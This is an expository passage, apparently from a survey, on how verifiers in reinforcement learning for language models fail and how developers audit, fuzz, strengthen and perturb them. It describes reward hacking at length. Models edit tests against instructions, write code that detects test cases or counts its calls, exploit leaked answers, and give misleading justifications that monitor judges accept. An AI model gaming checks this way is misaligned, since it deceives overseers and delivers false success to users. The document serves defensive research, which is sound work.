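Researchers have also tried training models without answer keys. In one method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each problem many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The verifier therefore measures agreement, and a group of eight identical answers gets the full reward whether or not the answer is right.

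Agreement rewards work surprisingly well at first. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers get the correct reward of 0 even when the label is also wrong.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 42, and a model answers 7, 7, 42, 13, 18, 25, 60 and 91. The label is 7, the most common answer, so both 7s are wrongly rewarded and 42 wrongly gets 0. The other five answers are wrong and correctly get 0, so five of the eight rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

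The study's two percentages also show how scattered the answers were. Rewards can be wrong only on the 63% of problems with a wrong label, yet just 8% of all rewards were wrong. If every problem had the same number of samples, about 13% of the rewards on those problems were wrong. A reward there is wrong only when the sample gives the most common answer or the correct one, so those two answers together made up only about 13% of the samples on those problems.

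A 92% accuracy rate still overstates the quality of the reward. When the label is wrong, every response that gets a reward of 1 is wrong, and GRPO strongly reinforces rewarded responses that are rare in their group. If two answers in sixteen match the label, each has an advantage of 2.56. Training probably still helps because the rewards are all correct when the label is correct. When wrong answers are scattered, the most common one may also change each time training returns to the problem, so the mistaken updates don't all push in the same direction.

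In that study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME without seeing any answers during this training. There is evidence that the model had already encountered those problems, which may explain part of the gain.

### Why agreement rewards collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain mathematically why the gains don't last. Let p be the probability that the model gives the most common answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The ideal result of one update is a new probability of

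p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 30% would rise to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real updates move the probability in the same direction, but by less. As long as the same answer stays the most common, its probability approaches 1.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Training makes the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, which helps on problems where that answer was right and hurts on the others. A wrong answer that was only slightly ahead at the start can become the only answer the model gives.

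He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with the real answers. Majority voting at first did as well as or better than training on the real answers on three benchmarks, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct rewards in this run dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. They also cite a run in another study where the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its reward rose.

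He et al. tried many settings and five rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement. Some choices delayed collapse, but even the most stable runs collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

They also trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using a related reward for confident responses. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was correct. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

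The model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems, but not during 600 steps of training on 32 or 128. With 32 problems, its answers to the same problem soon agreed almost completely. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behavior much. This makes agreement training safer for adapting a model to a few problems than for training it on a large collection.

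An average score can hide the early damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, average accuracy stayed level or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. The gains in average accuracy came from solving the remaining problems more reliably.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between samples can still be good evidence if the problem has many possible answers and the model's mistakes are scattered among them. In an invented example, a model answers correctly 30% of the time, and its samples are independent. The table shows how the strength of this evidence depends on the spread of the model's wrong answers.

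| Spread of the wrong answers | Chance that two matching answers are correct | Most common answer in a very large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 100 values | 95% | Correct |
| Evenly over 4 options | 42% | Correct |
| Half on one tempting mistake, half over 100 values | 42% | Wrong |

In the first row, two samples agree on the correct answer 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and on a wrong answer only 0.49% of the time. In the second row, wrong answers often match by chance, as in a multiple-choice test with five options. Taking more samples solves this problem, because the correct answer has a 30% share and each wrong option only 17.5%.

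In the third row, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. The tempting mistake has a 35% share, so it is almost always the majority answer in a large sample. As with the middle-element function, the samples agree on a mistake, but here their agreement produces the reward as well as false confidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 problems and 73.33% of 2024 AIME problems, so shared mistakes are common on hard problems even when the answers are free-form numbers.

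How strongly agreement suggests correctness also depends on whether the model was trained to agree. When a model without this training gives the same unusual number eight times, it could easily have given eight different ones. After agreement training, the same result may only show that the training worked. Developers who want to use agreement as a sign of correctness should measure it before they start rewarding it.

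A little outside information can prevent much of the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if an automatic pipeline can turn it into a formal statement and prove it in Lean. Across nine benchmarks, the method roughly matched training on the real answers. One model averaged 35.40 with the method and 35.56 with real answers. In another study, providing real answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems deliberately rather than at random.

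### Gains from random rewards

Even a real improvement in accuracy does not prove that the model learned anything from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so J is zero and training should have no consistent direction. The gains also depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

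Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the model. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping can leave a small bias toward what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in a style like computer code, which seems to suit these problems, and training made it do so more often.

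Another team attributes the gain to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.60% of the time, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark whose problems could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. This is strong evidence that the training data included many of the test problems, which would explain why the gain largely vanished on the newer AIME. Contamination doesn't explain how random rewards would help the model recall those problems, so clipping could still play a part.

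A third team argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that the strength of the starting model is more important. It also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that contamination of Qwen does not fully explain the gains. The three teams used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

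The dispute affects many other results. Gupta and Joshi found that of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. They recommend comparing against a run with random rewards and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected. If the model trained on random rewards improves just as much, the gain is not evidence that the verifier's rewards taught it to solve the problems.

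## Re-scoring and auditing with a stronger verifier

A developer who suspects an exploit can take responses that passed the training verifier, score them again with a stronger verifier, and report the share that fails. If 200 responses passed in training and 30 of them fail the new check, the share is 15%. Responses that failed in training don't need checking, because they can't be errors that the training verifier accepted.

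The stronger verifier must not have been used to train the model. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever its verifier accepts, including wrong answers, so re-scoring with that same verifier would mostly repeat its mistakes.

In the median example, the strong verifier could be the three original tests plus [1, 2, 3, 4], which the middle-element function fails. Suppose five of eight programs are correct and three return the middle element. All eight pass the original tests, but three fail the new one, so the rejected share is 37.5%. If all eight programs return the middle element, the rejected share is 100%.

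The new test works because it covers a case that the original tests miss. Adding a thousand more odd-length lists to the original tests would not reject any of these programs.

### Re-scoring with a panel of judges

The same check works when the verifier is a language model. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should contain. A judging model marked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

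Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The team checked both judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 steps, the team tested the model on 300 held-out questions per subject and identified the criteria the training judge had newly credited since the previous test. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so their figures are probably underestimates. With the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no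 upward trend.

Counting only new credits shows what the model is currently learning. A rejection rate over all credits would also include criteria the model met before training, which could hide a recent change.

The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising until about the end of training. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at its last checkpoint.

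This kind of re-scoring takes three judgments from expensive models for every criterion at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. Across the four main runs, this signal closely followed the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. It could help a developer decide when to stop training, but not identify which credits are wrong, and the evidence comes from one run per setting.

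### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with the strong judge, then asked the panel of three judges to compare its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

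On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including certain content, and less than 9% for being correct or avoiding faults. The model could therefore increase its reward by adding material, although the study doesn't prove that this caused the declines.

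Re-scoring with the same rubric would have missed the problem, just as rerunning the three odd-length tests in the median example would, even on a more reliable server. At least some audits should therefore judge the response against the original task, without the rubric or tests used in training.

### How many responses to audit

Suppose a developer audits 100 randomly chosen passing responses and finds no errors. If the true share of accepted errors is e and the audits are independent, the probability of this result is

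(1 − e)^100.

If 2.95% of passes were errors, the chance of finding none in 100 randomly chosen passes would be 5%. A developer whose 100 audits are all clean can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of passes are errors. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean audits. By this rule, showing that the share is below 1% takes about 300 clean audits, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

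The bound is much weaker if the audited responses come from the same groups. At Xin's correlation of 0.53 for groups of eight, the formula for effective sample size divides the number of audits by

1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71.

The 100 audits count as about 21 independent ones, so the upper bound rises to 3/21, or about 14%. This figure is approximate, partly because Xin's correlation probably reflects mostly correct answers that checkers rejected. If accepted errors were perfectly correlated, so that each group was either all errors or all correct, the bound would be about 24%.

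Developers should therefore spread audits over as many prompts as possible. Suppose an exploit passes in every response to one prompt in 200 and nowhere else. Auditing one response from each of 100 prompts has a 39% chance of finding it, while auditing every response to 12 prompts, about 100 in total, has only a 6% chance.

Rajan used one response per task to audit Open-SWE-Traces, a collection of successful coding attempts that Nvidia released in October 2026. Rajan sampled 400 rewarded attempts and compared each patch's behavior with that of the reference fix. The audit reached a result for 384 attempts and judged nine of them (2.3%) to be wrong fixes, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 4.4% that covers only sampling error. One of two screening models flagged another eight patches, but these got no further review.

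These calculations also require random selection. Checking the most suspicious responses first usually finds more exploits, but the share of exploits among those responses will overestimate the overall rate. A developer who wants to know whether perfect groups reflect skill should draw a separate random sample from those groups.

### Correcting training with audits

Audits can also change what the model learns. Egashira and colleagues did this by switching to a perfect verifier every few steps, but a developer can instead audit some of the passing responses at every step.

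Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. They then developed a method of this kind, which uses an audit to get the missing information.

The obvious correction is to push the model away from the errors that the audits found. But correct responses and errors depend on the same parameters, so this can make both rarer. Moya and colleagues therefore use only the part of the push that leaves the growth of the pass rate unchanged:

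correction = −λ × (the part of ∇h at right angles to ∇p).

Here p is the pass rate, h is the probability of the errors that audits find, ∇ is the direction of a small parameter change that raises a quantity fastest, and λ sets the strength.

If the verifier accepts every correct response, the pass rate is the share of correct responses plus the share of accepted errors. When the correction reduces accepted errors without changing the pass rate, correct responses must therefore increase by the same amount. Suppose the next update would raise accepted errors by 3 percentage points and lower correct responses by 1, raising the pass rate by 2. If a correction shifts 4 points from accepted errors to correct responses, the pass rate still rises by 2 points, but accepted errors fall by 1 and correct responses rise by 3.

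The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the reward for errors, and the audited errors have to be representative of the rest. In the digit-replacement task where ordinary GRPO left 2.2% of responses correct, the corrected model got 97.2% right when the team audited every accepted response and 95.2% right when they audited a random quarter of them.

This is a large improvement, but the task was artificial and the model had only 0.5 billion parameters. When Li, Wang and colleagues tried the original rule while training all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model, the model collapsed within one step, and they had to adapt the method.

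### Penalizing caught exploits

Li, Wang and colleagues studied a simpler approach, which is to audit some responses and change the reward of any exploit the audit catches. They asked which responses to audit on a limited budget and what reward a caught exploit should get.

Giving a detected exploit the same reward as any other failure may not discourage it. Suppose four of sixteen rollouts pass, all four are exploits, and the other twelve fail. If the audit catches all four and scores them as failures, all sixteen rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the update neither reinforces the exploits nor discourages them.

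To discourage it, the reward has to be lower than that of an ordinary failure. If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, Li, Wang and colleagues give a caught exploit

2b − a.

If a pass gets 1 and a failure gets 0, a caught exploit gets −1, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. In the group above, this changes each exploit's advantage from +1.68 to −1.68 and each failure's from −0.56 to +0.56, so the update discourages the exploit as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged it.

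They spend the budget auditing whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, because a pass has a larger advantage when fewer others in its group pass. If the only pass among sixteen samples is an exploit, one audit lowers its advantage from 3.75 to −3.75, a change of 7.5. If twelve of sixteen pass and all twelve are exploits, twelve audits lower their advantages by only about 1.1 each.

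They tested this with the `run_tests` exploit on LeetCode problems. Training lasted 40 steps and began with about a quarter of responses being exploits. The table shows how common exploits were in the last ten steps. Ranges cover three runs with different random seeds.

| Passing responses audited | Reward for a caught exploit | Exploits (% of responses) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None caught | 53.40 |
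| A third, chosen individually at random | Penalty | 45.62 to 55.78 |
| A third, in random whole groups | Penalty | 36.33 to 51.68 |
| A third, groups with the fewest passes first | Penalty | Near 0 in all three runs |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | Same as a failure | 46.37 |
| Eight groups with the fewest passes | Penalty | 0.04 |
| All | Same as a failure | 1.37 to 21.09 |
| All | Penalty | Near 0 |

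The results depended on which groups were audited and on whether a caught exploit was penalized more than an ordinary failure. Random audits did little even with the penalty, and auditing the groups with the fewest passes did little without it. Without the penalty, even auditing every pass left some exploits. Starting with the groups that had the fewest passes also took about half as many audits as random selection, because the audit budget was a share of the passes, and passes became rarer as the exploit disappeared.

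On held-out LeetCode problems, models trained with random group audits used the exploit in 49% to 62% of responses, compared with at most 0.3% for models trained with low-pass audits. But the number of problems solved correctly did not detectably differ between the two kinds of audit.

In Countdown-Code, the number game where a model can change the target, low-pass audits did improve ability. In one pair of runs, exploits made up 0.08% of late responses with low-pass audits, compared with 50.12% with random group audits, and the model trained with low-pass audits solved 5.3 percentage points more held-out problems. Across three pairs of runs, models trained with low-pass audits came within about two percentage points of the accuracy of models trained with every pass audited, using 28% as many audits.

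Another option is to audit at random and enlarge each penalty so that an exploit's average reward is the same as under a full audit. In Countdown-Code, a caught exploit received −5.94 instead of −0.8. This also suppressed the exploit, but the models' solve rate on held-out problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with low-pass audits. A further experiment with a similar correction suggested that noise in the updates was the main cause of the lower solve rate.

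An audit budget can also be too small. In LeetCode, low-pass audits of 20% of passes removed the exploit, but audits of 10% left it in more than 40% of late responses. A much heavier penalty at the 10% budget worked for about 15 steps, but then the exploit returned.

### When every rollout uses the exploit

Penalties stop working once every rollout in a group uses an exploit. If the audit catches all sixteen, they get the same penalty and every advantage is again zero. Low-pass auditing also reaches such a group last. A developer therefore has to start auditing while some rollouts still fail or solve the task properly. A method that doesn't subtract the group average, like the one Nie and colleagues used, could still discourage the exploit in such a group, but Li, Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

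The experiments also leave open whether exploits return over longer training. In both environments, the strong verifier was accurate and practical to run on everything, so the results don't show how well the method works when the verifier is often wrong or can't practically be run on everything.

### Testing the verifier before training

A developer can also look for a verifier's mistakes before the model finds them. One way is fuzzing, a software-testing method that runs a program on large numbers of unusual inputs. To fuzz a verifier, the developer generates responses known to be wrong and records which ones the verifier accepts.

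Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built verifiers with common bugs and then fixed them one at a time. A mathematics checker that took the first number in a response as its answer accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to 0. A check for contradictory answers, added between these two fixes, made no difference. A code verifier that accepted printed output passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. This fell to 26 when the function had to return the right value, and to 0 with hidden tests.

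Ray planted the bugs, so these rates don't measure how often real verifiers fail. But the method identifies which fix matters most for a given verifier without any model training.

Ray also tested existing tools. The mathematics library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which contained the correct number but didn't mark it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. Ray treats this narrower range as a tradeoff for strictness. The stricter checker still accepted all 40 correct responses in this test, but it might reject correct answers in other formats.

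A low error rate can also be meaningless. In a test of software commands, the tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong responses, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Fuzzing results should therefore include how many responses the verifier could read and how many correct ones it accepted.

Rajan applied a similar method to real scientific tasks by damaging the reference outputs in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Of the 40 graders tested, five accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when every location in the answer was missing. An AI agent had up to an hour to cheat each task. It finished four of the five with faulty graders and failed to cheat any of them, which suggests that a failed attack is weak evidence that a grader is sound.

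### Adding tests

When a test suite accepts wrong programs, the usual fix is to add tests. Zhang's audit of MBPP showed how a developer can find the tasks that need them most. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automated the fix for SWE-bench Verified. A language model first writes tests for code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass, and adds tests to reject them. For the task of computing a median, it might write the function that returns the middle element, then add a test with an even-length list to reject it.

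The method strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed, or 19.78%. As a result, the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. In one task, a patch had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only the password "secret", which was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed until they were tested with a numeric password.

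*Probe to Generate* (2026), which also adds tests to repository tasks, examined how such tests catch wrong patches. In 54.5% of the cases studied, the new test used inputs that separate a correct program from a nearly correct one, such as an even-length list. In another 40.9%, the new test checked the final result of a longer process, where the original test had checked only one part.

Added tests can also reject correct programs if they depend on details of the reference patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation, found 53 with new tests of this kind, and revised or removed those tests.

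Tests written by language models need particular care. In Rajan's attempt to repair hackable tasks, 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. A judging model was also unreliable at detecting whether a test blocked an exploit. In one run, it marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

Rajan requires each new test to pass on the reference fix and fail on the exploit. With this rule, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data. These tests could still reject other correct solutions, so they should also be run on valid programs written in a different way.

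Even careful repairs can leave exploits in a benchmark. The developers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then had a language model attack 100 of the remaining tasks, and it found exploits for 23. One task called for code that rewrites database queries, but the exploit looked up answers in a table of the 16 queries used in the tests.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

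A patch can pass good tests and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents that wrote the patches dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, couldn't revise their work after feedback.

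Newer benchmarks try to grade directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) presented one in *Introducing FrontierCode*, and Cognition's harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), followed in October. Maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria for their own projects. Solutions that fail any blocking criterion score zero, and the rest get a weighted score. Some criteria cover requirements the prompt doesn't state, such as fixing the same bug in a related part of the code.

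Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. Its other solutions didn't necessarily exploit the tests, because a change can work correctly but still fail on design or thoroughness. The benchmark measures a broader skill than passing tests, and a developer has to decide which of the two is the intended task.

Building such a benchmark takes a lot of work. More than 20 developers spent over 40 hours on each of their tasks. In 80% of tasks, the final reference solution differed from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers found subtle mistakes in the originals. Comparing a patch with the project's own fix is useful, but that fix can also be wrong.

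### When the strong verifier is wrong

If a strong verifier makes mistakes at known rates, a developer can correct for them. Let R be the share of passes that it rejects, s the share of wrong responses that it catches, and f the share of correct responses that it wrongly rejects. The true share of accepted errors is

(R − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the stronger verifier rejects 15% of passes, catches 80% of wrong responses (s) and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones (f). The estimated share of passes that are wrong is 0.10/0.75, or 13.3%. If f is 10%, the estimate drops to 7.1%. To estimate s and f, people have to check a sample of both the verifier's acceptances and its rejections. These checks matter because fewer than half of the programs that failed Zhang's stricter MBPP tests were actually wrong.

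An audit that finds no errors is also weaker evidence when the strong verifier misses some. If it catches only half of wrong responses, the upper bound on the error rate after 100 independent audits without a rejection is about 6% instead of 3%.

A strong verifier may miss the same errors as a weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted cases of wrongly given credit into three types: crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer never stated, and accepting a related claim in place of the required one. The weak verifier gave wrong credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the strong one still made all three types of error, in nearly the same proportions. A check that works differently, such as running the code or asking an expert, is more likely to catch what both verifiers miss.

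Audits vary greatly in the money and time they require. Rajan's audit of 400 coding attempts cost $2.51, because it mostly consisted of running short programs and asking inexpensive models to review the differences. Checking a long proof or a large software change may take an expert hours, which limits the audit to a small sample.

If a strong verifier's penalties become part of the reward, the model can learn to exploit that verifier too. A falling rejection rate could then mean that the model makes fewer errors, or that its remaining errors are ones the verifier misses. To tell which, the developer needs another check that has not influenced training.

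## Changing the task and examining the reasoning

A stronger verifier can catch exploits, but someone has to build it first. Developers can also change the task in a way that shouldn't matter to a skilled model and see whether the model still passes. Or they can examine the model's written reasoning or internal state to see how it reached its answer.

### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues call their renaming test isomorphic perturbation testing. In the simplest form of their puzzle, train0 carries a red car and goes east, while train1 carries a blue car and goes west. The model writes one rule to explain this, and the verifier checks it. A script then renames every train and car, so that train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, but keeps the colors and leaves each car on the same train. The verifier checks the original rule again, this time against the renamed puzzle.

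A rule about red cars passes both checks, because t1 still has a red car. The answer "train0 is eastbound" passes only the first check, because the renamed puzzle has no train0, so Helff and colleagues count it as a shortcut. The model answers only once, so the test works on models whose parameters and reasoning are hidden.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), which applies similar tests to a different kind of problem, defines a sound test as one that every correct candidate passes. A candidate that fails a sound test must be wrong, but an incorrect candidate can still pass. Renaming is a sound test for rules about color because such rules never mention a name. But if every red car in a puzzle is short, "carries a short car" will also pass both checks, whichever feature the puzzle's author had in mind.

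Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. The table shows how many answers at each level were shortcuts. The last column gives the percentage of the hardest puzzles that the model solved with a real rule.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44 |
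| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Shortcuts were more common on harder puzzles and with more reasoning effort. Helff and colleagues report totals of 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts for GPT-5-mini at low, medium and high effort, although the table's counts for high effort add up to 83. The extra effort also produced many more real rules.

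On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5-mini at high effort passed with about 110 real rules and 59 shortcuts, so about a third of its passes were errors that the verifier accepted. The share was about 96% for GPT-5-nano and under 1% for GPT-5. A pass from this verifier was therefore strong evidence of skill for GPT-5 but almost none for GPT-5-nano. These models are no longer current, so the counts are better evidence of what the test can find than of how today's models behave.

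Some of the shortcuts were disguised. On one puzzle GPT-5-mini just listed the eastbound trains, but on another GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule but referred to particular cars by name. A person skimming the answers could easily miss this, but renaming the cars exposes it.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because eight models apparently trained without it produced none. The comparison is imperfect, since two OLMo-3 models that had gone through RLVR also produced none, and the team could only presume how OpenAI's models were trained. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR than OLMo-3, produced 13 shortcuts.

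Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that used the renamed puzzles. With the original verifier, the rewards on original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward on original puzzles then kept rising while the reward on renamed puzzles leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the other verifier, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run with each verifier, but nothing else differed between the runs.

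### Changing the numbers or the wording

Renaming catches only exploits that depend on names. A model that disables the tests will pass every version of a task, and the function that returns the middle element will pass with any new numbers as long as the lists have odd length. Developers have to guess what an exploit might depend on and change that.

Reward sometimes depends on wording. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained a model with GRPO against a judge that scored each step of its reasoning. When the researchers rephrased the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so that part of the gain had come from its wording.

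Changing the numbers in a problem, such as raising the limit from 20 to 30 in the prime-number problem, can reveal a memorized answer. Unlike renaming the trains, this change requires a new answer, and even a skilled model can make a mistake. The new version may also be harder, since a model might reliably add the primes below 20 but sometimes overlook 23 or 29.

That model has a brittle skill. It lacks the full skill as defined here because it no longer succeeds when the task changes, but it did not exploit the verifier, since its original answers were correct. It probably needs more varied practice rather than a better verifier.

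The wrong answers can help tell the two apart. If the model still answers 77, it has probably memorized the number. If it answers 106 instead of 129, it seems to have used the right method and missed 23. Developers can also make the problem easier by asking for the sum of the primes below 18, which is 58. Anyone who can add the primes below 20 should be able to do this, so failure is harder to explain as brittle skill.

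### Replacing a leaked answer

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the answer disguised as a problem number. To find out which responses relied on the leak, they replaced the correct number with a wrong one. They counted a response as an exploit if the model answered correctly with the original number but incorrectly with the replacement.

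*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test and shows that leaked answers can hide a model's lack of skill. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on problems with leaked answers. It answered 67.9% of new problems correctly when they also leaked the answer, but only 5.7% of its responses passed the test with the wrong number. A copy trained on clean problems reached 48.4%.

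A wrong answer in the prompt can mislead a model that could have solved the problem by itself. Failing this test therefore shows that the model relied on the leak, not that it lacks the skill. Removing the leak is a better way to measure what the model can do without help, and SWE-bench Pro V2 did this by blocking GitHub.

Both versions of the test require a developer to know where the leak is, so they are more useful for measuring a suspected exploit than for finding a new one.

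### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for coding tasks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. If the task is to find the median of a list, for example, this could mean changing the expected answer for [3, 1, 2] from 2 to 3. A program could then pass only by violating the description.

Each task had two versions. One changed a single expected answer, and the other added a second test that required a different answer for the same input, so no consistent program could pass. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

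The study used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve whole software projects, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. When a single expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the project tasks and 2.9% of the shorter problems. When tests contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the project tasks.

Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that recognized the test case, or that counted its calls so it could return a different answer the second time. On one task, GPT-5 created an object that was treated as equal to any piece of text, so it passed two tests that required different text.

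The results depended heavily on the instructions. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest, while OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% of the time under the strictest. On the project tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's pass rate only from 66% to 54%, but the rate fell to 9% when the model could submit a message asking for human help. Because the pass rate on impossible tasks depends on both the model and its instructions, a developer who wants to know what happens in training should use the training prompt.

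A pass on an impossible task shows what a model will do when an honest attempt cannot succeed. It doesn't show how often the model cheats on tasks it can solve, so a developer can't subtract the pass rate on impossible tasks from an ordinary score. Failing every impossible task is also weak evidence that ordinary passes are sound. For example, the function that returns the middle element would fail the altered median test because it returns 2 for [3, 1, 2], but it would pass the original tests despite being wrong on lists of even length.

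Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier, whereas Helff and colleagues found more shortcuts on harder train puzzles. The difference may come from whether an honest solution can pass. The train puzzles have honest solutions, but these become harder to find as difficulty increases, which makes the shortcut relatively more attractive. On an impossible task, no honest solution passes, so difficulty matters mainly because a complicated project takes longer to understand, even for a model that is only trying to pass the tests.

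GPT-5 and o3 date from 2025, but Gupta and Joshi cite a more recent benchmark of 13 frontier models that use software tools on ordinary, solvable tasks. Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Securing the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success, so the models apparently did not need the exploits to complete the tasks.

### How early the reward becomes available

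A model's written reasoning may not reveal the shortcut it used, which limits any check that has a judge read the reasoning, including CoT-Pass@K. Zhong and colleagues could measure the problem because every pass on an impossible task is a known case of cheating. When two Claude models were asked to flag cheating in the records of these attempts, they caught 86% to 89% of it on the shorter problems but only 42% to 65% on the project tasks. In one record, a model had to stop some code from using an outdated setting, but the altered test required that setting. The model kept the setting, citing "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted this.

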